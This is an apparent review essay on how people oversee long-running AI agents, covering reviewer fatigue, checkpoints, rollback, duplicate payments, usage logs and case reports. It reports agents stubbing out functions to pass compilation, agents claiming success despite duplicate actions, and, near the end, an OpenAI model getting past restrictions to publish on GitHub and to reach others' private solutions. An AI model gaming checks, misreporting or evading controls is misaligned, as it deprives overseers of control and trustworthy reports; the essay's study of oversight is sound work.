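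A better display helps people check finished work faster, but may not help them check it more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. The 12 participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary display. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the study was too small for that difference to mean much. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them, even when the agent was wrong about having met a requirement.

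The agent can also decide for itself when to ask. This suits the problem that Yang and colleagues identified, because a question such as "Should I delete only your files?" can supply the missing rule before anyone reviews an action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies also liked clarifying questions, but the researchers expect that asking about every decision would overburden people. (Usage records show how often agents ask in practice.)

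These experiments don't compare the four arrangements on the same tasks, but the arrangements have different weaknesses. An agent that doesn't notice it is uncertain won't ask, so relying on its questions can't replace requiring approval for irreversible actions. Approving a plan settles the direction and scope of the work but doesn't cover what the agent discovers later. Reviewing finished work makes sense where tests are good and mistakes are easy to undo. Approving individual actions is worth the interruption mainly when the loss would be large and permanent, and only if the approval prompt makes the consequences clear.

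### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human oversight has a more basic problem than fatigue, which reviewers can relieve by taking a break. An overseer has to understand the task, follow a rapid stream of actions and foresee their consequences, but people who hand their work to an agent get less practice at that work and so become worse at judging it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

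Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success, models may learn to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans that people approve without much thought. The next model would then be trained on those careless approvals and would encourage more of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but don't show that it has happened.

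Some of their remedies make people think before they approve. A reviewer might record an independent judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about which assumption the approval depends on. Other remedies reduce the load on reviewers, such as having the agent present a completed unit of work for review as a whole, or checking routine properties automatically. They also recommend breaks, rotation between reviewers, regular practice at doing the work without AI, and choosing overseers who don't benefit when the agent gets its approval.

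Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. The second is that better explanations may solve the problem. They reply that explanations can also create misplaced trust, which fits what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. The third is that better-aligned models may make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers is a poor way to get them.

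The evidence is stronger for immediate fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, too quickly for their skills to have decayed. Much of the evidence for long-term decline comes from older automation or from different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

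That study also gives some support to one of the more practical remedies, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. Practice may account for part of the improvement. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment was a planted error, and an organisation could use the same method to measure its own *q*. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, observing 50 real errors takes about 50,000 requests, whereas planting 50 could give an estimate within weeks. The estimate may be too high if reviewers become more alert because they expect a test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may judge employees by results originally meant for deciding who needs a break.

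## Engineering tests: what checkpoints and rollback can undo

People who approve an agent's actions miss many of the bad ones, so a principal needs a way to undo what gets through. Databases and operating systems have had tools to do this for decades. In 2026, several groups tested how well those tools work for restoring agents.

### What a checkpoint saves

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that each saves one of three layers. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the agent's own state, such as its messages, results so far and pending steps. The agents Hermes and Cline mainly save project files. E2B, which runs agents on isolated cloud machines, saves a whole machine, including its running programs. Restoring any of these layers does not reverse changes to the outside world, such as to bank balances or other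 people's inboxes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in these systems and that even fewer could undo outside effects.

Rollback is limited more by what it can restore than by its speed. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that resetting a project's files with Git, the standard version-control program, takes a second or less, and saving a virtual machine takes two seconds or less. But a Git reset doesn't restore running programs, so an agent that resets in the middle of debugging loses that session.

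A checkpoint may also save less time than the work it preserves took. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, interrupted a coding agent on 12 tasks and compared its recovery with and without each checkpoint. On the ten tasks where recovery succeeded, the first checkpoint preserved 156 seconds of work on average and saved 100 seconds. A second one, a step later, preserved 42 seconds of work and saved nothing. An agent that loses work works out the solution again instead of replaying its old steps, which may take more or less time than before. Young's formula for checkpoint intervals assumes that redoing an hour of lost work takes an hour. These runs had only three or four steps, though, with most of the work in the first, so later checkpoints could save much more time in a run that lasts for days.

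### Tools for undoing changes

Version control keeps earlier versions of files. The agent can also work in an isolated copy that nobody else depends on, and the principal later adopts or discards the result.

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undoing an agent's work preserves changes that other people made later. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's change in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, after it and as it stands now, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict. In a similar database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started,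 so a check against that state would have missed the loss.

Whether an undo command works can depend on details the agent doesn't see. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Other tools control when a change takes effect. A staged change waits in a queue until something releases it. A transaction groups actions so that all of them take effect or none do. Most outside services can't take part in a shared transaction, so engineers pair each action with a compensating one, such as a booking with a cancellation.

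*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates that last approach by logging each tool call and running the paired compensation after a failure. If it can't find a compensation for a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects. This default is dangerous because some calls that do have side effects, such as sending an email, can't be compensated. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats every unrecognised tool as irreversible, which may lead to unnecessary approval requests but is much safer.

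### A trip booked for the wrong date

Suppose a client asks for a trip on 14 May and the agent reads the date as 4 May. The agent books a $600 flight with free cancellation for a day and a $300 hotel room with a $60 cancellation fee. It pays for both, adds the trip to a shared calendar file and emails the itinerary to the client. An hour later it notices the mistake.

| Layer | What restoring or offsetting it fixes | What remains |
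|---|---|---|
| Agent's context and plan | The agent stops working from the wrong date, if the checkpoint predates the misreading | Both bookings, which the agent may no longer remember |
| Files | The calendar returns to its earlier version | Anything colleagues arranged around the wrong entry |
| Bookings and payments | Cancelling recovers $840 of the $900 | The $60 fee, a wait for the refunds, and perhaps higher prices for the right date |
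| Email | A correction gives the client the right date | The client has read the first email and may have acted on it |

The order of these repairs matters. If the principal rewinds the agent's context before the agent cancels the bookings, the agent may lose the booking references it needs to cancel them. The harness should therefore record outside actions somewhere that a rollback doesn't touch.

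Holding the email back would have been better than correcting it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds irreversible actions until the rest of the work has settled, using a similar holiday booking as an example. The researchers tested it on 500 cases in which the work failed or was abandoned, so no message should have gone out, and none did. Compensation alone let out 400 messages, and restoring a checkpoint and trying again let out 200. In another 500 cases, where the message should have gone out, it always did. Two older methods also let nothing out once the researchers had set them up for email, so the result supports holding messages in general, not just Atomix. But when the researchers deliberately gave the message the wrong label, 300 got out.

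A hold alone would not have saved this trip. Both bookings succeeded, so the system would have treated the work as settled and released an email with the wrong date. Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense, but developers can add a check that does. Here, comparing the booked date with the client's message before the payment would have been enough.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

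Suppose instead that the agent pays for the flight and crashes before it records the payment. Ordinary software deals with this by attaching a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each request. After a crash, the program sends the same request with the same key, and the bank recognises the duplicate and ignores it.

An agent restored from a checkpoint writes its request again, often with a new key. In an experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent paid again in all 10 trials after it was restored to a checkpoint from just before a payment. It never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore. The test was small, with one model, a simulated bank and a checkpoint in the worst possible place. However, *ACRFence* also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated actions or related problems in all of them.

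Changing when the agent records the payment doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and forced a failure between the action and the saved record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 when the agent acted before recording, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded before acting, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Because every run included a forced failure, these figures don't measure how often these errors occur in practice.

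In a larger test of more ordinary tasks, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks, 1,735 runs in all, and restored a random checkpoint from each run. In 67% of runs, the checkpoint omitted something inside the system that later steps needed. In 28%, it combined parts from different moments, such as a record that the tests had passed and a file from before the fix. E2B's whole-machine snapshots had neither problem. Only 2% of runs left behind an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of, but few of the tasks involved outside services. In 68% of runs, the agent did something materially different the second time, which is a problem only if someone had approved or verified the first version.

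Developers can't always rely on the documentation, either. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI's documentation says that a restored run doesn't repeat completed work, but in the test it did. LangGraph avoided repeating work after a planned pause but not after a crash. Khan also had several processes answer the same paused approval request at once, and the approved action usually ran once for each of them, so a single approval could lead to several payments.

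### When checking first is not enough

An agent that checks whether a payment went through before trying again can still pay twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs in which requests to services such as billing, email and ticketing timed out or otherwise failed. When the request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, leading models almost never repeated it (0.5%), because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and then the first request arrived. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

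Li proves that checking can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take to arrive. Without one, the agent can't tell a late request from a lost one. If it always retries within an hour, any request that takes longer to arrive becomes a duplicate. Waiting two minutes worked almost perfectly when every delay was 90 seconds, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16% of runs.

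Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' result, because Li's agents still had the first request in their context and could copy its key, while a restored agent has lost that request. The harness should therefore create the key, store it outside the checkpoint and attach it to any later attempt at the same action. It also has to recognise a repeated attempt, which is harder when the agent has reworded it. Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model for this but haven't tested it.

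Asking a person also helped. When a service offered no way to check what had happened, leading models asked a simulated operator in 87% of cases, and duplicates occurred in 13%. When the models could check, they did that instead of asking, and duplicates occurred in about 30%. However, the simulated operator always knew what had happened, which a real person might not.

### Restoring the plan that failed

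An agent restored perfectly to an earlier state may still repeat its mistake. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, the AI annotator judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35. It judged that the restored agent would have repeated the fault in 56, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and that in the other four the error had already spread to shared state outside the agent. A rollback also needs a trigger, and most of these runs had none.

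*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a stuck agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to and summarise what it has learned. The system restores the agent's context and files together, then adds the summary to the context. On 82 engineering tasks, two GPT-5.4 models completed more work this way than by continuing from where they were stuck or by starting over with notes from earlier attempts. But the tasks suited the method, because the test environment reported the first unmet requirement after each attempt. An agent on a real job seldom gets such clear evidence that it should go back. The system also can't undo effects outside the workspace, such as a message the agent has sent.

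### Auditing each stage before the next

Another approach stops a false belief from reaching the next stage. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a job among three roles, all normally played by the same model. A manager keeps a record of the task and assigns one piece of work at a time. An executor does that piece with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the files and applications but cannot change them or see the executor's reasoning. The manager marks work as done only if the auditor found evidence for it.

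In tests with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised success from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine desktop applications with the command line. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%. On the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, success rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, so the agent still failed more than nine times in ten. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 20.6% to 35.3% on 34 of those tasks, or from seven tasks to twelve. (The OSWorld comparisons are looser, because the baseline agents operated the computer in a different way.)

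The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench and 3.6 times as many output tokens on OSWorld, but 24% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench. Auditing accounted for 19% to 38% of the total. On 17 game-related tasks, the harness tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeat attempts. The harness also differs from the ordinary agent in other ways, including its fresh contexts and separate task record, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the audits.

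In one example, an agent had to take screenshots of the errors in a spreadsheet and then repair them. Once an error was repaired, the agent could no longer capture it. The ordinary agent started repairs before it had all the screenshots. In the audited run, the manager's record listed the missing screenshots as unfinished work, so the executor took them before making repairs.

An audit takes place after the executor has finished a stage, so it can't prevent harm within that stage. In the travel example, an auditor could catch the wrong date before the client was emailed only if booking the trip and sending the email were separate stages. Protecting the money as well would require an audit between choosing the trip and paying for it.

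### How much discretion these tools can add

With staging, a scheduled review can catch some irreversible errors before they happen. In the review-interval model, irreversible errors cause losses of *mL* per hour however often someone reviews the work. If the harness holds each irreversible action until the next review, and the reviewer catches a share *q* of the bad ones, those losses fall to (1 − *q*)*mL*. The agent can keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the held actions. With a review every 3.2 hours, an email would wait 1.6 hours on average, which is fine for an itinerary but too long for a warning about a security breach. Also, *q* may be low if the reviewer has thirty held emails to read at once.

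Backups can remove the need for some approvals, but perhaps not many. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, such as customer service, through a policy that required approval for risky actions. The policy would have required 1,904 approvals. Backing up private files before the agent added to them reduced this to 1,903. They tested only this kind of backup, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents, which spend much of their time editing files.

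All of these tools depend on correct labels, as shown by the messages that slipped past Atomix's hold. A member of Waghmare and Sufi's own team reviewed 148 of their reversibility labels with AI help, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 as less reversible than originally labeled. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which depends on where the tool is used. A principal who wants to rely on an undo should test it on the actual system after other people have made later changes.

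Rollback cannot undo a disclosure, although replacing a leaked password may limit the damage. Harm to people can also outlast the repair. If an agent leaves someone off the payroll, the employer can send the money a week later, but the employee may already have missed a rent payment.

An agent also cannot undo what other people have done in response to its actions. The client who received the wrong itinerary may have moved a meeting, and the people invited to that meeting may have changed their own plans. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's actions may also require changing what other agents have done. It proposes classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for any that nobody can compensate for.

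## Usage records: how much freedom people give agents

Requiring explicit authorisation for every irreversible action is practical only if agents take such actions fairly rarely. Experiments can't establish how often this happens in real use, because the experimenter chooses the tasks. The companies that sell agents have logs of real work, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published analyses of theirs in 2026. The logs also show how long people let agents work alone and how often they step in.

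### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of data. One comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Claude's public API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Anthropic can't link those calls into sessions, so it analysed each one separately. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't inspect the records by hand, so they had Claude classify them and checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

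A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months studied. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users was growing fast then, and Anthropic suggests that people were also returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

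A request to fix one line of code needs only a short turn, so the short median doesn't mean that people give agents little freedom. The longest turns are better evidence of how much freedom people will give, but their length depends heavily on who is using the product and for what.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

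Some of this may reflect who keeps using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had started about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may also be the same corrections made in a different way. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt.

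On the API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The share falls partly because approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get more complex.

Independent data show that users interrupt agents much less and often correct them afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, in which the median turn lasted about 20 seconds. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, but by then the agent had stopped, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

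Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, though it concedes that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments. Baumann and colleagues found that agents stopped to ask far less often than in Anthropic's data, and less often than users interrupted them. The two studies covered different groups of users and may have counted stops differently, so it isn't clear how much a principal can rely on an agent to ask.

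In Anthropic's data, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Decisions to take irreversible actions tend to be of the second kind.

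### How often an agent does something irreversible

Claude classified 0.8% of the API tool calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having a human involved in some way. The 73% is an upper bound because Anthropic's check found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but sometimes wrong when it classified a call as having one.

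The 0.8% rate applies to each action, so the risk grows with the length of the run. If actions were independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action in a run of *n* tool calls would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ. Sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Baumann et al., 2026) averaged about 59 tool calls, based on the paper's totals. Benchmark tasks in *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026), which each take an agent hours, averaged 90.

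| Tool calls in the run | Irreversible actions on average | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 90 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 500 | 4 | 98% |

Real actions aren't independent of each other, because they depend on the job and the stage of the work. A customer-service agent may send messages all day, while a coding agent in a sandbox may edit files for hours without doing anything permanent. Agents also tend to publish or send things after preparing them, and an agent that emails one person on a list will probably email the rest.

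Suppose that only one run in twenty contains any irreversible actions, and that each of those runs contains 16 of them in 100 calls. Irreversible actions still make up 0.8% of all calls, but the chance that a given run contains at least one is 5%, not 55%. If the runs were five times as long and had the same mix, the chance would still be 5%, not 98%. Clustering therefore changes the chance of at least one irreversible action (the last column) but not the average number per run (the middle column). For a particular agent, the chance may be close to zero or one, and the list of tools it can use is a better guide than the average across all customers.

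The 0.8% figure is uncertain. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, and because Anthropic sampled calls, not runs, jobs with many repeated edits count for more. Claude also had to judge reversibility from a single call and its context. When a reviewer rechecked Waghmare and Sufi's labels, nearly all the changes were towards "less reversible". If Claude missed half of the irreversible actions, the true rate would be 1.6%, and a run of 100 independent actions would have an 80% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

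Even so, the low rate makes approval gates more practical. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would stop a 500-call run about four times on average, and a reviewer can consider four requests carefully. An agent that sends 80 messages in a run needs a different arrangement, such as an approved template and a fixed list of recipients.

People may not be present for the actions that matter most. If human involvement and irreversibility were unrelated, at least one call in about 460 would be both irreversible and unattended. The true share is lower if customers focus their supervision on risky steps, and higher if they leave agents alone in jobs such as sending routine messages. In one example, Claude rated agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit on scales from 1 to 10, and they averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone executed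 the trades.

### Larger requests

OpenAI's data show that Codex users are asking for larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model read requests to Codex and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who sent a request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

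These are shares of users, and the share of requests is probably much smaller. If about one request in 680 is eight hours long, someone who sends 200 requests in a month has a 25.6% chance of sending at least one that long. The share of users would also rise if people sent more requests with the same mix of lengths.

Johnston and colleagues checked the model's estimates on 1,000 competitive programming problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This shows that the model can distinguish easier problems from harder ones, but not that it can identify a full day's work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, calls the estimates directional.

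An agent given an eight-hour task may finish much sooner, and the user may step in several times along the way, so the request doesn't give the agent eight hours of freedom. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work, so people seem to hand over a large piece of work and then adjust it in smaller steps.

In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, compared with 10.7% of Codex users within OpenAI. Of the OpenAI users, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on the day the researchers measured, while the heaviest 1% of users totaled at least about 71 hours a day across all their agents.

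### More agent hours than anyone can read

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the measure adds up the running time of all the agents, including those that other agents started, and that the August figure comes to 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day. It measures activity, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much useful research as people.

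The ratio was higher at Anthropic, where by August interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). If an hour of agent work takes six minutes to read, as in the earlier example, an employee at that ratio would spend 36 minutes of every hour reading. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

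Agents often sit idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle employee. The waiting justifies giving agents more discretion if it delays something valuable or if their questions aren't worth the interruption, but the 80% figure doesn't show whether either is true.

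### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, as measured by METR, with the 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The difference between them is a poor measure of unused ability because a time horizon is measured in human working time. An agent that works eight times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 38 minutes, slightly less than the 99.9th percentile turn.

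The steady growth of the longest turns is better evidence. If people gave agents more freedom only because the models improved, turn lengths should have jumped with each new release, and they didn't. People may have been slowly catching up with what the models could already do. But product improvements or more ambitious projects could have produced the same steady growth, and it doesn't show how much ability remains unused.

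Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But new models came out during those months, and better models need less help. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the freedom employees gave Claude Code kept pace with its ability or lagged behind.

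By contrast, OpenAI's records from its researchers show that over roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex work. The figure covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could establish, and these may be easier to check than most research.

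An agent that a user interrupts might have succeeded without the interruption. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which the agent may well have needed. In another 17%, users stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% of interruptions came from users who already had enough help to continue on their own, and 5% from users who had changed their minds about what they wanted.

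OpenAI's November update, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), shows that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share doubled from 23% to 46%. These figures are a minimum for what the agents could do alone, because they would have succeeded at some of the other tasks even if people hadn't intervened.

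Suppose agents complete 35 tasks in 100 alone and another 35 after someone steps in. Without help they would complete between 35 and 70, and the overhang is the number they would complete beyond the first 35. A company could measure it by withholding interventions at random on tasks where failure does no harm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test.

The right amount of freedom probably also differs by type of work. OpenAI's agents did far better at checking training runs than at writing inference code, so the same freedom could be too little for one and too much for the other. Yet in Wu and colleagues' survey, the levels of autonomy that developers reported varied much more between developers than between activities. That suggests people set an agent's freedom largely by temperament or habit. If so, some people are restricting agents that could do more, others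 are trusting agents with work the agents often get wrong, and an average across all users would hide both mistakes.

Even a well-measured overhang would show only that agents could finish more work alone, not that they should be free to make payments or delete records.

### What nobody noticed, and what other companies do

A log records an intervention only if someone noticed a reason to intervene. Suppose two people each use the same agent for 100 sessions, and it makes a serious mistake in 20 of each person's sessions. An attentive user catches 18 of the mistakes and a distracted one catches four. The distracted user's log contains fewer interventions, so the agent looks more trustworthy in that log if the 16 missed mistakes stay hidden. A fall in interventions can therefore mean that agents have improved or that people are paying less attention, and the experiments on human approval make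 the second explanation hard to dismiss. OpenAI's figures for running time and success also don't show the security breach by its agents that led it to pause some training in July 2026.

Both companies see only the use of their own models. Anthropic may miss human review that takes place in a customer's own software. To protect customers' privacy, it also left out types of activity that too few of them engaged in. OpenAI's researchers are far from typical users because they have unlimited access to agents and know them unusually well.

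Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at AI use among business customers of the payments company Ramp. If agents worked around the clock without direction, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Sunday's actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions (6.5%). Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

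The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The weekly pattern is consistent with an employee starting five agents on Tuesday morning and not checking them until the afternoon, or with a run that lasts from Monday to Thursday. But it makes it unlikely that agents working for days without any human prompt account for much of these businesses' use.

A company that wants to know whether it gives its agents the right amount of freedom has to look at runs in which nobody intervened. It could pick some at random and have someone check the work in full, including any changes made outside the agent's workspace. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if a check of 300 runs found no serious errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or one serious error a day for a company with a hundred such runs a day.

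## Case reports: long runs that succeeded and long runs that went wrong

Usage logs can show how often people step in, but little about why a particular run went well or badly. Accounts of individual runs provide some of that information. Developers, users and AI companies published several in 2025 and 2026, including one about a very large job that agents finished in less than two weeks.

### A million lines in eleven days

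Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks of kinds that another language, Rust, largely prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines to Rust in May 2026. One engineer supervised up to about 64 Claude agents at a time. After 11 days, the new version passed the whole test suite and replaced the old one in Bun's main codebase. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

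Nobody could have read all the new code in that time. Reading the 1,009,272 added lines at one line per second would take 280 hours, and 11 days have only 264. Sumner relied mostly on automatic checks. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks of the program's behaviour. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. The Rust compiler, which does not build code that breaks its rules, reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. At least two other agents reviewed every change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and their only job was to find faults.

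Sumner could also abandon the work at any point. The agents wrote to a separate branch, and Sumner said in a May comment, reposted by the Hacker News user legerdemain, that very likely none of the code would be kept. He expanded the work in stages, from three hours of planning to a trial on three files and then to all 1,448. Even merging the branch didn't release the code to Bun's users. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison confirmed that an installed copy contained a newer Bun than any public release.

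The agents made many mistakes. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a folder began running commands that hid or discarded one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within hours. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the process, so the port's operating horizon was much shorter than 11 days.

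The tests also missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and the team has fixed them all. One involved a line of code that looks almost the same in both languages. It runs in every Zig build but is omitted from the Rust release build, so the feature worked in test builds and failed for users. Bun's developers can correct such mistakes by releasing a new version.

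This job was unusually favourable because the old program provided an exact standard of correctness, which most long jobs lack. Sumner also has a stake in the result. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a Claude model that the company had not yet released.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built an internal model to work alone for very long periods on difficult, open-ended problems. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave its staff limited, monitored access to the model, it often kept looking for ways past the restrictions it ran into. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

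In one run, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest instructs entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent about an hour getting past the limits that should have kept it from publishing. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which found the idea during an outside evaluation and credited the source.

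In another run, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automatic control blocked it, the model got around the control and told the user it was doing so. A safeguard that checked each action separately could not detect the problem, but anyone reading the whole record would have seen what the model was trying to do.

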